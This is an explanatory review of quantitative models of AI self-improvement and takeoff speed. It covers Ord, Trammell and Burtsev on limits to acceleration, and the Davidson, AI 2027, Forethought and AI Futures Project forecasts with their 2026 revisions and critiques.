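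| Length of rounds, in years | Gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 10, 100, … | never infinite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 1, 10, 100, … | never infinite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | total gain never exceeds 2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1, 1, … | infinite after 2 years |

Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on shrink toward zero, but too slowly to keep their total length finite. A thousand of them take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4. In the last row, by contrast, the gains never increase, and growth is singular only because the rounds get shorter.

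The theorem classifies curves by what happens at infinity, which can be a poor guide to how fast they rise. Ord compares two extreme loops. In one, each round multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth round takes 1/n of a year. In the other, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year. If both start at A = 1, the multiplying loop produces a 620-digit number in about two years, although it never becomes infinite. The adding loop becomes infinite after about 101 years, but after 50 years it has gained only 69 points. People living through a takeoff would have much more reason to fear the multiplying loop.

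Ord also warns against treating a shrinking doubling time as a sign of singular growth. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year. Its doubling time would shrink toward zero, but the measure would not become infinite at any date.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The idea of an AI system that speeds up its own next round of improvement goes back at least to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The same researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Computing speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

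Solomonoff's own calculation also depended on money. He assumed that human researchers halved the cost of computing every four years, and that an equal force of AI researchers would cut the halving time to two years. If people then spent enough each year to buy, at starting prices, AI equal to all human computer scientists, his equations would reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. He thought growth of at least 100-fold in about 11 years was very likely, but he did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold.

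According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed need not double each round, because a quadratic rise would be enough, though a linear one would not. If successive generations of machines are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the original, the rounds shrink too slowly, to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the first round's length.

The singularity in Solomonoff's example could still happen if ideas became harder to find. With λ = 1 and the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, and the total time would rise from 4 years to 4.7. A minimum time for designing and making a new chip would matter much more.

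### A minimum generation time

Suppose no new generation of computers can take less than three months:

| Years | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two histories are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so until then nobody could tell from the record alone which one was under way. Growth with the minimum then becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. If each round added a fixed amount to the speed instead of doubling it, growth would become linear.

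Ord thinks it very likely that rounds have a minimum length, and he finds the exponential case quite plausible. He describes an explosion with four phases. Progress is first exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally, growth levels off as the system approaches some limit on capability.

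The minimum time varies greatly by kind of improvement. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop, while a better pretraining method takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same.

A takeoff without a singularity could still be dangerous. If AI progress ran steadily at ten times its old pace, as Ord describes, AI would advance by what used to be 20 years of progress while a government spent two years writing a rule. A company with a three-month lead would be ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Ord also worries that research on making AI safe might speed up less than research on making it more capable, and that bigger jumps between models would leave society less chance to learn from the problems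 of intermediate ones.

### Retraining

A better pretraining method does not improve an AI researcher until a company has trained a new model with it, so training time is an important part of generation time. Epoch AI calculated in July 2025, using data on 38 models, that training runs for leading language models had become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020.

Epoch expected this trend to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. A longer run uses more computing time, but it has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. In a simple model of this trade-off, the best length is one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of algorithms and chips. Epoch estimated that algorithms improve threefold and chips 1.35-fold each year, which makes the best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would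 fall to about one month.

Companies could shorten training runs by using part of each efficiency gain to save time. Eth and Davidson, at Forethought, give the example of a 30-fold gain when runs take two months. A company could cut the runs to a third of their length, about 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Some of the workarounds for scarce chips, such as better prompts and scaffolding, would also help, because they need no new pretraining run.

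Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives rough estimates of how much retraining would delay an explosion in two scenarios. In the first, software has to double in efficiency about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, used only to halve the length of training runs. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. In the second, more extreme scenario, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two, which slows the acceleration much more.

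Davidson's other answer comes from a simulation in which AI research is already about ten times as fast as in 2025 when full automation begins. The table gives the number of months until the simulated AI becomes infinitely capable:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
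| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. This delay is larger than the 20% estimate because the simulation starts with long training runs, whereas the estimate assumes that companies have been shortening them all along. Retraining would therefore slow the explosion more if AI research were automated suddenly than if it were automated gradually.

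Some of the simulated delay arises because retraining takes up half the chips, which would otherwise all do research. The simulation also updates a single model continuously, so each better algorithm helps at once, and it sets no minimum training time. With a minimum, capability could still rise very fast, but it could not become infinite at any date. Davidson's claim that retraining would delay an explosion but not block it is sound if "explosion" means accelerating progress, but it holds for singular growth only if training time can shrink toward zero.

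### Work that cannot be divided

Some of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order. Some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments at once without making each one finish sooner. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) combines this limit with the difficulty of coordinating many researchers.

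His example is a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort is whichever is smaller:

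**useful effort = min(L, P)**

L is the amount of research input, and P is the amount that existing methods can use at once. If a company has 10,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 1,000, another 10,000 would add nothing. Better ways of sharing results and assigning tasks could raise P to 2,000 and double the useful effort with no new researchers.

This cap differs from the duplication that λ describes in Jones's formula. With λ = 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more would speed it up further. Trammell finds it implausible that adding researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

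A company also could not avoid the limit by trying every possible setting of a model's parameters at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, even if each parameter can take only two values. A device that stored them all using today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how fast P grows. Trammell describes three cases:

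- P grows at least as fast as research input. The cap never matters, and the usual models are right.
- P grows more slowly than research input, but fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- P grows only fast enough to keep progress exponential. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

With the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which give an r of 1.2, the middle case is narrow. When software efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too. If P also doubles, progress becomes 7% faster, as before. If P is the binding limit and rises by 87%, progress becomes only 3% faster. If P rises by 78%, the pace stays the same, and if it rises by less, progress slows.

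In this model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion from software alone, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. Most estimates of r come from periods when the number of researchers grew fairly slowly. Trammell thinks P kept up with them and was rarely the main bottleneck. Data from those periods are therefore little help in predicting what would happen if the workforce grew a thousandfold in a year.

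Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records immediately. P could therefore jump when AI takes over the research, but it would remain finite. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, by getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares this ability in AI systems and human experts, and treats it as a separate way for AI to make more progress with the same computing power.

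AI teams may also gain from variety. Like Lambert, Trammell sees the similarity of copies as a weakness, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell proposes measuring the cap by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers would look for the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. They could then improve the software that coordinates the agents and see how much that size changes.

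If 10 agents cut the training cost by 10% in one week, 100 agents by 18%, and 1,000 agents by 19%, the useful limit would appear to be around 100 agents. If new coordination software then let 1,000 agents cut the cost by 30%, the limit would have risen, and the effort spent on that software would give a first idea of how hard P is to improve.

The fixed period only partly separates crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem, because a larger team gets further in a week and so reaches the harder ideas sooner. Researchers could add a comparison that holds total work constant: 10 agents for 100 days, 100 agents for 10 days, and 1,000 agents for one day. If the small team did better, it would mainly be because it could build on its own earlier results. Researchers would also have to give each agent the same computing power, or a shortage of chips could look like poor coordination.

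A small model's training runs are short, so the experiment would reveal more about coordination than about the delays of training a leading model.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement leads to a larger one the next time around the loop. Epidemiologists ask a similar question about outbreaks, which grow if each infected person infects more than one other on average. The time between infections determines how quickly they grow.

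Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, on a logarithmic scale. Four quantities then describe the loop:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a rise in capability could increase later research productivity.
- The transmitted fraction, χ (chi), is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- The hardening rate, σ (here not the elasticity of substitution), is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.
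- The delay, τ (tau), is the time before an improvement returns as greater research productivity.

The reproduction number is

**R = χa / σ**

Suppose a 1% gain in capability could raise research productivity by 1.5%, but only 60% of that increase gets through the development process, so productivity actually rises by 0.9%. If the same gain in capability makes further progress 0.75% harder, R is 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, and improvements grow from one cycle to the next. If slow human review cut the share that gets through to 40%, R would be 0.8 and improvements would shrink with each cycle.

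In the simplest case, research is fully automated and none of the gain is lost between systems. The gain is then λ and the hardening rate is β, so Burtsev's R equals the returns to research, r. His model adds an explicit delay and allows some of the gain to be lost before it reaches the next system.

The delay does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast improvements can build on one another. Even if research is extremely fast, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R per delay. With an R of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a 1% lead grows to 1.2% after six months and doubles in about 1.9 years. If the delay falls to one month, the lead doubles in less than four months.

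Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress is not proof that AI is driving its own improvement. Conversely, a loop with an R slightly above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress.

Burtsev expects R to fall as researchers use up what a given approach to AI has to offer. A breakthrough could then raise it again, so there might be several bursts of acceleration with slower periods between them. To illustrate, he simulates progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across many tasks, and then superintelligence. The delay is half a year throughout:

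| Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the gains to show different patterns and the 24 years to match surveys of experts, so these are not forecasts. With a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but the passage from AGI to superintelligence is still 19 years shorter than without feedback.

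The bottom row shows that a delay doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. The system goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay, so none of the improvements that AGI brings to research have taken effect by then. The improvements that help it get there were already under way when it reached AGI.

Laboratories can also form a feedback loop by using each other's improvements. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1, so keeping R below 1 in every company would not be enough to prevent acceleration across the industry. In Burtsev's simulations, an open group of developers that shared its advances went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, even though the open group put 20% less effort into research.

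### What the three models leave unmeasured

Ord, Trammell and Burtsev agree that extra researchers cannot speed up progress without limit. Ord's limit is the shortest possible round, Trammell's is the amount of work that can usefully happen at once, and Burtsev's is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. These limits can shift as technology improves, and all three models allow progress to accelerate for a long time.

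Delay determines whether growth is singular in Ord's model, but not whether improvements grow in Burtsev's. These results are compatible because, with a fixed delay and an R that stays above 1, progress can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Trammell's cap could take effect before either of the other two limits, and Burtsev notes that a lack of coordination may limit research before the delay does.

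Each model depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. Ord does not estimate how short a generation could become. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Trammell does not estimate how fast P grows, and writes that the question "has barely been studied". Burtsev found no direct measurements of the recursive gain, the transmitted fraction or the hardening rate, and he assumes a half-year delay.

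The delay is probably the easiest of these to measure. A company could calculate it from its own records by noting when it discovered each improvement and when a model containing that improvement began to do research. The time between model releases would be a poor substitute because companies work on several models at once. If an idea from January goes into a training run in March, and the finished model starts helping researchers in July, the delay is six months, even if the company releases a new model every eight weeks.

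## How takeoff forecasts use the model

Takeoff forecasters have to choose how to measure effort and difficulty, decide which bottlenecks to include, and supply the numbers. Nobody has measured most of those numbers, so forecasters estimate them using surveys, extrapolation and judgement. These choices explain much of the variation in their predicted dates.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model around effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Starting from comparisons with the human brain, he estimated how much effective compute an AI system would need to do every task in AI research, and how much less it would need to do 20% of them. In this model, takeoff is the time it takes to go from the lower amount to the higher one.

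Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI does enough of the research by the halfway point to double the pace, the second half takes one year instead of two, and the whole takeoff takes three years instead of four.

Research effort in this model comes from human researchers, AI doing the tasks it can already do, and computing power. Difficulty follows Jones's formula. The model also includes research on chips and growing spending on them, which most later forecasts of a software intelligence explosion leave out.

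With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then grew faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the same equations give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson did not claim that the model was a good description of progress after full automation, the stage that later forecasters concentrated on.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

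In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a company that automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later.

The calculation behind the second half of the story comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They divide takeoff into three steps between four milestones:

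- A superhuman coder does the best engineer's coding 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human researcher.
- A superintelligence is far better than the best person at every mental task.

For each step they estimate how long people would need without AI's help, using a fixed amount of computing power. This is their measure of difficulty. Their measure of effort is how many times as fast research goes with AI as without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the calendar time, as in Bostrom's fraction. The last column below assumes that the speed-up rises by a steady percentage as the work proceeds:

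| Step | Time without AI | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| To superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The three steps would take 118 years of human research, but with AI's speed-up they take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in every number, gives a median of about a year. Progress accelerates because research effort grows faster than difficulty. The last step requires 24 times as much human research as the first, but AI's speed-up is 50 times as great at the start of the last step as at the start of the first.

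The speed-up figures already include the effect of the main bottlenecks. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times as fast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would make research only five times as fast. People would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run.

The difficulty estimates are extremely uncertain. For the last step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research. If the true figure were 9,500 years instead of 95, that step would take 16 years at the same speed-ups, and the takeoff would be slow. So the published interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

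### The inputs to Forethought's model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts later, when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers that each think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed and that AI labour grows in proportion to software quality. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between AI labour and computing power. This is the disputed middle case, in which scarce chips weaken the feedback loop but don't put a ceiling on research effort.

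The first input is the initial speed-up. In Forethought's formula, AI labour 900 times as great as the human labour it replaces makes software progress about 15 times as fast. The 30-fold increase in thinking speed contributes a factor of 5.5, and the 30-fold increase in the number of researchers contributes only 2.8, because some work is duplicated. A survey of five AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 when they estimated the total directly, and 28 when they estimated the gain from each source separately. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

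The second input is r, the returns to research. Forethought begins with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
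| Researchers no longer get hardware of a new scale | 1.7 |
| Good ideas become scarcer before full automation | 1.2 |

Some evidence supports each adjustment, but the sizes are mostly judgement calls. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

The third input is how much better software could become. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ computing operations, and Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸. On these figures, software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, though the estimate could be off by a factor of 100 either way.

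Forethought expects the limit to be well beyond human learning. By age 30, a person's brain has about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience, whereas developers of language models often aim for 20 tokens of training data per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a system could learn as much as a person with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation. It could also learn from better material and use methods that are biologically impossible. Forethought allows for a further improvement by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰.

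Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the total room for improvement equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress. The gains would be far larger than any researchers have recorded, and Forethought calls this estimate especially uncertain.

### One run of the model

The model moves forward one doubling of software at a time:

**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))**

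The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. Forethought's median estimate is 0.3, so doubling the researchers makes progress 23% faster. After each doubling, r falls by a constant amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit of software.

Forethought estimates that software has recently doubled about every three months, where a doubling is any improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Software supplied about half of recent AI progress and chips the other half, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The median limit of 11 years of overall progress is therefore 88 doublings away.

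With the median inputs, the run goes as follows:

| Years of AI progress completed | Months elapsed | r | Software pace compared with 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 8 times |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 10.0 times |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 10.7 times |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 9.5 times |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 6.6 times |
| 5 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 3.4 times |

Progress accelerates for only about five months, until r falls below 1. The first year still brings about 4.4 years of AI progress, mostly because of the initial speed-up, since the feedback loop raises the pace by at most a third. The large initial jump in speed gradually fades, whereas a constant r of 1.2 would produce a singularity.

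Forethought then ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The more likely outcome is about three years of AI progress in a year or less, roughly the gain from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, starting from systems that already match the best human researchers. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a new approach to AI or far more room for improvement than Forethought expects. By a rough calculation, Forethought puts only about 20% of its probability on explosions faster than the median one in *Takeoff Forecast*.

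Forethought also tried two variants. Adding the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one is 19%. Retraining slows the acceleration, but companies can also lengthen training runs as progress slows, which softens the decline. In the other variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%, although Forethought attributes this to the higher r and more distant limits it used for an earlier starting point.

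### Which inputs matter most

Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything in Forethought's model happen twice as fast. The other inputs have less obvious effects. The next table changes one input at a time and gives the years of AI progress in the first year, which is 4.4 with the median inputs. For the first three inputs it uses the values that Forethought chose for its own graphs, and for the last it uses the ends of Forethought's range:

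| Input | Low value | Progress | High value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.1 years | 32 | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research, r | 0.6 | 1.5 years | 2.4 | 10.3 years |
| Limit of software | 7 years | 3.6 years | 14 years | 4.9 years |
| Effect of more researchers, p | 0.15 | 4.3 years | 0.6 | 4.5 years |

The outcome is most sensitive to r, the returns to research. Doubling r adds far more progress than multiplying the initial speed-up by four, and halving r removes almost as much as dividing the speed-up by four. If r starts at 2.4 instead of 1.2, progress accelerates for 51 doublings instead of 15, and the software nearly reaches its limit within the year. If r starts at 0.6, progress slows from the start.

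The distance to the limit makes little difference in the median run, because r falls below 1 long before the software reaches it. The distance matters much more when r is high. If r is 2.4 and the limit is only 7 years of progress away, the first year could not bring ten years of progress, however fast the software improved.

The rule that r falls steadily toward zero is a guess. Forethought notes that r could fall much faster if further gains needed huge experiments, or could stay near its starting value until just before the limit.

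### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It runs from the present to superintelligence and includes growth in the supply of chips. Its main addition is a separate measure of research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

Coding skill lets a laboratory run its experiments sooner, while research taste determines how much it learns from each one. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. Once AI writes the code almost instantly, better coding cannot raise that number much. But if the best researcher's taste lets them learn 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a typical researcher does, an AI with the same taste would learn as much from 100 experiments as the typical researcher would from 370.

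The figure of 3.7 was Eli Lifland's median estimate. He raised it to 4 in August 2026 after seeing early results from a test of research taste (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. In the second, AI's research taste improves to match the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

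Research effort combines coding labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste. Difficulty comes from ideas getting harder to find as software improves, and from the amount of effective compute AI needs to reach each milestone. The original model estimated that amount for the automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon.

The project tests whether taste alone could drive an explosion by comparing how fast AI's taste improves with how fast ideas get harder to find. With the median inputs, taste alone could not, because each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In the older *AI 2027* calculation, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take about 4.2 and 2.9 months under the old assumption, and 7.2 and 8.6 months under the new one.

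Because the inputs are uncertain, results vary across simulations. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of them, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. These figures count only improvements in research taste. The full model also includes growth in chips and further automation of coding, which make takeoff faster. With Lifland's inputs, getting from automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of simulations.

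### Why automated coding moved later

With Lifland's median inputs, the 2025 timelines model behind *AI 2027* had put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. Very little of that change came from new evidence about AI. The project attributes the five years to four causes:

- About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI helps with research before it fully automates coding.
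- About one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mainly how the time horizon grows.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting computing power for experiments, which the old model left out.

Part of the first change corrected a mistake about recalcitrance. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research work, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, whereas in Jones's formula the extra speed gradually fades. The project had not noticed this assumption until it rebuilt the model. It also found an error in how the old code estimated AI's usefulness at intermediate levels, and replaced the method with a more pessimistic one.

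The shape of the time-horizon curve also affected the forecast. The authors expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, which would require the horizon to become infinite at some point, so they prefer a curve that grows faster than exponentially. Switching to a plain exponential, with Daniel Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. But an exponential with the more recent doubling time of four months gave 2030. Both curves fit the data so far about equally well, so forecasters could agree on every measurement and still differ by years.

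### The 2026 revisions

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030.

For the August update, they added two other ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times as fast engineers work with AI. In the simplest version of this method, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

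This calculation is easy to check and very sensitive to its inputs. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the date would be a year later, in May 2029. If it were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, the date would be around September 2027. If the doubling time were 3.5 months and the other inputs were unchanged, the date would be November 2027.

All three methods produced similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs to match their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

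The August version also simulates the training of each new model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In his personal forecast, Halstead also gave a 25% chance that delays the model omits would make it take at least six months to get from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their original scenario with actual events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this figure to about 75%.

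The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

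To update the forecast, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI's speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to match an estimate of 1.2 for May, because in many of the fastest histories it had risen too steeply to match both estimates. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Cotra (2026) extrapolated to a similarly early date in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

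The filtered result warrants some caution because the observation had less than a 4% chance under the model. The model's structure may therefore be wrong as well as its inputs, and filtering can correct only the inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

### Objections to the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the speed-up gives no information about one crucial part of the model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People who expect slow progress often think this step depends on data from outside AI research. Anthropic could be automating its own research quickly and still need that data.

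Tadepalli also questions how much of the speed-up came from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes progress 24% faster with no further help from AI. If that happened at Anthropic, the 1.7 figure overstates AI's contribution, and the filter keeps histories in which the feedback loop is too strong.

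Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks AI capability turns into research labour much faster than he had believed, so he considers an intelligence explosion more likely. But Anthropic's training computation was still growing while progress doubled in speed, so the evidence counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in chips, but not against the view that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace. He writes that it "could still go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

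### Precise outputs from guessed inputs

A more general criticism is that these models turn guesses into precise dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected to the forecast of when AI would automate coding and advised readers to prefer plans that would still work if AI developed very differently. The same objection applies to takeoff, where there is less evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their 2025 takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuition. Forethought lists "garbage in, garbage out" among its model's limitations and advises readers to trust at most one significant figure.

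In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters answered that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence themselves. They argued that people without a model would still have to rely on intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

Their experience partly supports this. Because the old model was explicit, they could see that it had left out diminishing returns and calculate how much the mistake had mattered, which would have been impossible with only a feeling that 2027 was likely. A model also shows which disagreements are worth resolving. In Forethought's model, better evidence about r would narrow the forecast far more than better evidence about duplicated work.

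But the reply does not justify much confidence in the probabilities. They depend on the range from which the simulation draws r, such as 0.4 to 3.6, and the simulation cannot test whether that range is right. The AI Futures Project delayed its forecast dates by about five years when it rebuilt its model, then reversed most of that change within a year. Changes that large suggest the uncertainty about how to build the model is at least as great as the uncertainty about any single input.

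### The models compared

| Model | Effort | Difficulty | Bottlenecks included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, 2023 | people, AI on the tasks it can do, computing power | ideas get harder to find; effective compute needed for full automation | tasks AI cannot do, scarce chips | artificial general intelligence in 2040 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | AI's speed-up of research, from 5 to 2,000 times | years of human research per milestone | fixed training computation, waiting for experiments | about 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
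| Forethought, 2025 | AI labour with fixed computing power | falling r, limit of software | scarce chips, duplicated work; retraining in one variant | 57% chance of 3 years' progress in one, 18% chance of 10 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | coding labour, experiments, research taste | ideas get harder to find; effective compute needed for each milestone | scarce chips for experiments, slower growth in chips and staff | superhuman coder in December 2031; 26% chance of automated coder to superintelligence in under a year |
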